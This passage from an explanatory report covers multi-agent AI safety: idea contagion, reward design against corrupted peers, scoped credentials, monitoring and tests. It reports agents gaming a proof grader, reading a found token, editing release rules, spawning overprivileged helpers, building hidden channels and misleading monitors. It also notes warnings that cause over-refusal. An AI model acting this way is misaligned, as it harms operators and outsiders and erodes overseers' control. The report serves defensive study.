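In their first setting, six agents worked on a shared coding project. One had instructions to spread an idea that the researchers had refined over many rounds to make it as infectious as possible. Some ideas were mostly harmless, such as devotion to whales, while others were clearly harmful, such as AI supremacy over humans. The researchers counted an agent as converted only if its final notes clearly promoted the idea.

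The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The harmless ideas generally spread more easily. When the first agent could reach the others only through one intermediary, few agents adopted any idea.

Converted agents rarely took seriously harmful actions. In 20 trials of the AI supremacy idea with Gemini, only one group sent a command to the system that managed its servers. However, agents often discussed isolating or "purging" peers that had not joined them.

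A second setting tested whether ideas could survive a long chain of brief meetings, with each agent's conversation history erased between meetings. The ideas often kept spreading but lost their original meaning. In one chain, a claim about American dominance became a concern about the stability of the servers' technology. Some versions, however, kept their original meaning over ten meetings.

The researchers also tested messages designed to make agents take a specific action, such as deleting files. These spread steadily through Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku, while Sonnet 4.6 was immune. GPT-5.4 had resisted the idea of AI supremacy in the coding project, so a model can reject a harmful idea and still be susceptible to harmful requests.

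Simple measures contained the spread. A short warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune, even when the researchers tried to develop messages that would overcome the warning. Warned agents sometimes persuaded the sender to delete the idea. Agents with their own tasks were less likely to pass an idea on, often because they focused on their work and forgot. Agents that had saved the message in their standing instructions converted the next agent in 55% of attempts, compared with 17% for agents that had saved it in an ordinary file. An operator can therefore slow the spread by making the standing instructions read-only.

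Papadopoulos and colleagues could not get a purely text-based message to spread through a simulated social network. They also found several attempts to do this on Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, but no sign that any had been very successful.

Anderson cautions that these results may partly reflect the difficulty of inventing ideas in a laboratory that would spread in real groups. The agents at OpenAI, for example, took up a joint project that seemed likely to help with a problem many of them already had. A warning might also make agents refuse harmless requests, as Peigné and colleagues found with general warnings.

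Agents can also fail together without persuading one another. As Anderson points out, many agents may work in the same codebase or read the same website, and something there could mislead all of them at once. Warning agents about their peers would not help, because no peer is involved. A monitor running on the same model could be misled in the same way, so Anderson recommends monitoring the agents with a different model, ideally one from a different family.

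## Matching training objectives to channels and credentials

A developer can train an agent to cooperate with senders that the platform has identified and to refuse instructions that arrive any other way. Training can also take away reward when the team's work harms people outside the team. If the training fails, the agent's credentials limit the damage.

### A combined objective

Suppose each training attempt scores

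r = T − v·H

where T is the team's result and H is any loss that T leaves out, such as a leaked key or another team's broken service. The weight v sets how much those losses count. If a fraction p of attempts include an attacker, the developer can look for the policy with the highest value of

J = (1 − p)·E[r with honest peers] + p·min E[r with an attacker]

The minimum means the attacker does as much damage as the training setup allows. The objective is an ordinary shared reward when p = 0 and v = 0, and training against attackers only when p = 1.

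The table gives invented scores for four policies, and p is 10% in the last two columns. One kind of attacker can only leave notes in unverified places, such as code comments, while the other can also take over a member of the team.

| Policy | Honest peers | Attacker leaves notes | Attacker controls a member | J, notes only | J, either attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow everyone | 10 | −30 | −30 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
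| Follow nobody | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Follow verified senders | 9 | 9 | −30 | 9.0 | 5.1 |
| Follow verified senders, but check unusual requests | 8.5 | 8.5 | 6 | 8.5 | 8.3 |

Training without attackers favours agents that follow instructions from everyone. If the attackers in training only leave notes, it favours agents that follow verified senders without question, and slightly discourages checking what those senders ask for. Training rewards these checks only if some of the verified peers are corrupt.

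After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it would expand multi-agent training to make agents "adversarially robust over non-verified channels". The July message board was a non-verified channel, so the plan addresses what happened. This training alone would not prepare an agent for a compromised fellow agent with a valid label.

The effectiveness of the term for outside harm depends on how well the grader distinguishes harmful favours from harmless ones. Suppose a harmful favour gives the team a gain of g, and the grader detects it with probability d and imposes a penalty F. The team loses on average from the favour when F > g/d. But the grader will also wrongly penalise some fraction f of harmless favours, each worth b, and these remain worthwhile only when F < b/f. With g = 4, d = 20%, b = 1 and f = 1%, any penalty between 20 and 100 meets both conditions. If f rises to 10%, no penalty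 can meet both, because it would have to be above 20 and below 10. The developer then has to improve the grader or remove the access that makes the harm possible.

Penalties can also teach a model to avoid detection. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it modified the classifier that monitors its training environments to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

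### One coding team

Suppose a company gives the job of adding a feature to its app to four agents, supervised by one of its engineers.

| Agent | Takes work from | Its credential permits | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The engineer | Creating and closing tasks | One working day |
| Coder | The orchestrator | Editing the feature's files on a separate branch | Until the task closes, at most 4 hours |
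| Tester | The orchestrator | Reading that branch and running tests in a sandbox | 1 hour |
| Releaser | The orchestrator, after the engineer approves | Releasing one approved version to the app's own servers | 10 minutes, one use |

The coder, tester and releaser can send each other information, such as which test failed, but can't assign each other work. This arrangement suits current agents. Anthropic found that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they work with long-lived peers and no clear hierarchy.

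Short lifetimes reduce the value of a stolen key. A thief who copies a key at a random moment can use it for half its lifetime on average, which is 5 minutes for the releaser's key and 45 days for a 90-day key. But short-lived keys make the system that renews them more important. According to OpenAI, agents exploited a flaw in such a system in June to exchange their ordinary shared credential for an administrator's. A renewal should therefore never add permissions.

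Now suppose the coder finds that a live settings file, which another team also uses, is blocking the feature. The coder asks the releaser to change the file.

1. The platform labels the message as coming from the coder. The coder can't assign work, so the releaser treats the message as information.
2. The releaser's credential doesn't cover the settings file. It declines and passes the request to the orchestrator.
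3. The change goes beyond the task the engineer set, so the orchestrator asks the engineer and names the other team that uses the file.
4. If the engineer and the other team agree, the platform issues a credential for that one change. The log records that the coder asked, the engineer approved and the releaser acted.

Training should include several versions of this request. When the engineer approves it, the team should earn full reward only for making the change, so that it can't do well by refusing everything. When the request appears in a code comment signed "orchestrator", the team should earn full reward for ignoring it and finishing the feature. When a compromised tester sends it with a valid label, the team should earn full reward only if one of the agents asks the engineer. But the agents should usually obey an order to stop, even from a sender they doubt, because stopping does little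 harm. This follows from the reasoning behind the trust threshold.

The training is still necessary even with the credentials. The coder is allowed to edit the feature's files, and if another service reads those files, a permitted edit can still break that service. Only the term for outside harm, or a check that covers the other service, gives the agents an incentive to avoid this.

But the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on safety tests of its newest flagship model, shows that training doesn't make the credentials unnecessary either. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own coding tasks with simulated tools, and its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one flagged case, Astra was debugging duplicate notifications when it found a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it edited the release script to add an exception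 to a rule that allowed releases only from the main branch, then tried to release unreviewed code. In a third, it created an hourly helper agent, gave it every available action and switched off approval for each one.

In the coding team, the platform would hold the token where no agent could read it, keep the release rule outside the files the coder can edit, and stop any agent from giving a helper more access than its task needs. Astra's total number of flags fell, but flags for searching for credentials became more frequent. Better average behaviour is therefore a poor reason to leave credentials where agents can read them.

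### What OpenAI and Anthropic have changed

Both companies have separated agents from shared infrastructure. OpenAI has removed the package repository from its research sandboxes and requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network control. Anthropic blocks outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, requires internal services to verify each other's identity, and has retired some shared services. It made most of these changes before July. It also asks outside testers who use its models without cyber safeguards to keep keys outside the test environment and to check that every task can be solved.

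Monitoring has become faster. OpenAI's monitors read agents' reasoning and actions and alert staff. Staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic has a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs.

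But a monitor that relies on a model's reasoning can repeat the model's errors. In a later assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real systems, Anthropic tested its monitors on the transcripts. The live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but those that review transcripts afterwards missed the most serious case because Claude Mythos 5 had written that its environment was simulated and they treated this as true.

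Instructions and surrounding software had some of the largest measured effects. OpenAI's preliminary finding was that its production system prompt and harness (the software around the model) could cut break-ins by a factor of more than 100 compared with the simple, generic prompts it uses to test research models. Its report mentions the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the Codex harness in another, so it is unclear which setup produced the figure. The comparison also changed the prompt and the software together, so it can't separate their effects.

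The UK's AI Security Institute isolated the effect of wording more closely, according to the Astra system card. In simulated cyber exercises, Astra attacked open-source projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the exercise was simulated, so the rates may not carry over to real systems. Anthropic now asks testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment, which can be false.

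The companies have changed training too. OpenAI says it is giving more weight to alignment in the rewards of its most capable models, adding training on actions that harm third parties, and setting thresholds for intervening in a training run. Anthropic had already frozen changes to its training environments for about a month in April, and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as rewarding cheating or setting broken tasks. It later found that adding alignment environments to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. But each of the four incidents involved an agent working alone, so this is little evidence of how Claude treats peer agents.

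### Tests of agents that meet other agents

OpenAI has begun to test directly whether its models respond to agents they were not meant to contact. In one test, an agent given a browsing task had no internet connection but could reach a simulated message board that contained instructions to disclose private information, promise future favours or approve illicit access.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
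|---|---|---|
| Engaged with the message board | 84% | 27% |
| Followed its unauthorised instructions | 52% | 0% |

On tasks like those behind the July attack, 43% of the Sol transcripts OpenAI sampled included speculation about other agents and how to contact them. Astra considered this in under 4% of cases and arguably attempted contact in 0.2%.

This is a large improvement on an unverified channel. However, an agent that ignored every peer would also follow 0% of the instructions, so the result needs a matching test of legitimate requests. The test also gave a single agent messages written in advance, whereas a live group can respond, persist and divide up work. Anderson warns that many current evaluation methods won't extend simply to groups. OpenAI adds that in internal testing it noticed agents contacting the same user's other agents inside the Codex harness, and that none of its measurements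 cover this behavior.

Astra also resisted injected instructions better than Sol, but the gain was much smaller against attacks from outside OpenAI's own training programme. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it trained through self-play, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. GPT-Red's indirect attacks, which reach the model through documents or tools, succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and 0.21% against Astra. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would have fallen from about 44% to 3%. For attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan, that chance fell from 27.0% to 8.5%.

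Another OpenAI test varied the model and a written policy on when to ask the user for approval. The figures are the percentage of simulated office tasks with a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorised payment.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The policy more than halved Sol's rate and barely changed Astra's, which suggests that Astra had already learned much of what the policy requires. Astra differs from Sol in its pre-training data, its reinforcement learning and its abilities, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences explains the result.

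### DeepMind's hundred provers

In September 2026, Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The agents' official channels were a public message board, direct messages and a shared library, to which the system automatically added every proof the grader accepted. Their prompt forbade cheating and warned that the organisers would detect it and give no credit for it.

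After 57 minutes, the group had honestly solved 37 problems. An agent called prover-theta then found a flaw in the grader that let it pass off a trivial statement as one of the conjectures. Other agents looking through the library for good techniques found prover-theta's false proofs and copied the method. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the other 34 problems.

The researchers sorted the agents into four groups:

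- Exploiters (9%) disregarded the rule and cheated.
- Converts (5%) refused at first and cheated later.
- Whistleblowers (24%) refused and opposed the cheating.
- The remaining 62% never noticed it.

The contest rules gave the converts a reason to change their minds. Each problem closed permanently once a proof was accepted, so an honest agent that needed half an hour would have found nothing left to solve. Some agents had also seen false proofs accepted without penalty and concluded that the warning in the prompt was a bluff.

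Agents that opposed the cheating used the same channels as those that cheated. Prover-beta examined the library and warned three peers privately. Prover-rho confirmed that the flaw worked, declined to use it, posted a public warning and filed a bug report. Others boycotted the contest or demanded that the organisers cancel the cheats' credit. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, notes that even some agents that had converted to cheating proposed repairs to the grader. None of this stopped the cheating. Nobody was reading the complaints during the run, and the agents had no way to dispute a proof or remove it from the library.

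### Open channels or isolation

DeepMind's researchers argue that denying agents legitimate channels encourages them to build hidden ones. The Indian Express quotes their advice to offer "attractive, structured, auditable, and monitored communication channels" instead. They also recommend graduated sanctions, which start small and increase with repeated violations. The idea comes from Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources.

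Events at OpenAI support the first part of this argument. OpenAI meant its agents to remain isolated from one another in most training and evaluation, but the agents built message boards in the package repository. Clark describes another case from mid-June, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's were supposed only to read the web but found a way to write to an obscure German wiki. They left about 18,000 posts there, which they used to share answers and ways around their restrictions. Isolation that is designed but not enforced can be worse than an open channel, because nobody monitors the channel the agents find.

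Open channels are not necessarily safer than effective isolation. The Next Web concludes that cutting off communication would not have prevented the cheating and would have removed the audit. Isolation would not have stopped prover-theta, which found the flaw by itself. But the method spread mainly through the library, so isolated agents would probably have cheated less. The organisers could also have audited the proofs themselves, since every submission passed through their grader.

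An official channel may also teach agents the habit of looking for one another, as OpenAI believes its collaboration tool did. And a visible channel helps only if somebody acts on what they see there. OpenAI staff had noticed the first message board by June but let the test continue.

It is unclear whether the open channels led to the whistleblowing. None of OpenAI's agents tried to alert a human in July, but they differed from the whistleblowers' group in their models, training, tasks and instructions. Although the cheating recurred in independent runs at DeepMind, according to The Next Web, a case study of agents with open channels can't show what the same agents would have done without them.

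Giving agents the power to punish one another is risky because attackers may be in the majority. Whistleblowers outnumbered cheats at DeepMind, but on OpenAI's board nearly all the established members joined the attack, so a vote would have favoured the attackers. Sanctions that a person can reverse are safer. For example, any agent could put a suspicious proof on hold until somebody checks it. A 30-minute hold on every new proof would have lasted longer than the whole episode.

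The choice should depend on whether the work requires cooperation. Agents taking separate tests don't need to talk to each other, so the developer should isolate them and verify that the isolation holds. They still need a monitored line to a person and a way to stop. In one incident that Anthropic assessed, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. Agents on a coding team need to talk to each other, and an open, logged channel is better than forcing them to leave notes in files.

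### Experiments that change only the training

Several experiments come close to isolating the effect of training. The Pong study varied only the reward, but its players were small networks with no credentials. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues varied the training cases for one language model at a time, but tested it on trivia. Pan and colleagues compared evolving attackers with fixed ones, but included no agents trained only on a shared reward.

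Anthropic has made the closest comparison for agents that can do real damage. It trained an Opus-class model on 80 environments in which cheating could earn a reward, then put the model through simulated versions of the summer's incidents. The trained model showed a tendency to break out of its sandbox and attack simulated outside systems. Before this training, the same model misbehaved less. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating in training can produce such conduct. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effects of cooperative and adversarial rewards, or show how much additional reinforcement learning of any kind would have changed the model.

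### A controlled comparison

A direct test would give copies of one model the same coding tasks, tools, prompts and permissions, and vary only the reward.

| Arm | Reward during training |
|---|---|
| Untrained | No further training |
| Shared reward | The team's result |
| Adversarial | +1 when an attack fails, −1 when it succeeds |
| Mixed | The team's result plus the attack score, minus a weighted loss to outsiders |

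All the trained arms should meet the same honest and corrupted peers. If only the adversarial arm met attackers, the experiment would vary the agents' experience as well as their reward. The attackers would have to come from a fixed pool, because attackers that kept learning would develop different attacks against each arm. The final tests could include adaptive attackers. A further arm, trained for the same length of time on single-agent tasks, would show the effect of extra training alone. Another arm, trained with the mixed reward but without its term for outsiders, would show the effect of that term.

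The researchers would then test every arm twice, once with honest peers and once with one corrupted peer, and measure four outcomes.

| Outcome | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Task success | Hidden tests of the finished feature |
| Unauthorised access | The platform's log, including attempts it blocked |
| Harm to outsiders | Tests of other teams' services before the change, after it and after undoing it |
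| Acceptance of correction | Share of genuine stop orders obeyed, sent directly and through the orchestrator, with forged orders mixed in |

Suppose unauthorised access rises from 4% of runs with honest peers to 12% with a corrupted one in the untrained arm, and from 5% to 30% in the shared-reward arm. The increase is 8 percentage points in the first and 25 in the second, so cooperative training would account for 17 points of extra vulnerability. If the shared-reward arm already had much more unauthorised access than the untrained arm with honest peers, the training would have taught agents to exceed their permissions even without an attacker. If agents in the adversarial arm had little unauthorised access but poor task success, they would have learned to refuse too much. If they also ignored genuine stop orders, they would have learned to resist their principals.

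Reliably detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 5% takes about 430 independent runs per group, and detecting one between 1% and 0.5% takes about 4,700. Training results also depend on chance, as they did in the lever game, so each group needs several separately trained copies. Testing one copy thousands of times would measure that copy precisely but would not show what its reward usually produces.

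The researchers should also repeat the tests with one shared credential instead of separate, short-lived ones. If the training arms differ greatly with the shared credential but hardly at all with separate ones, tight permissions can make up for many flaws in training. If harm to outsiders still differs between arms when every agent stays within its permissions, the developer has to correct the reward.
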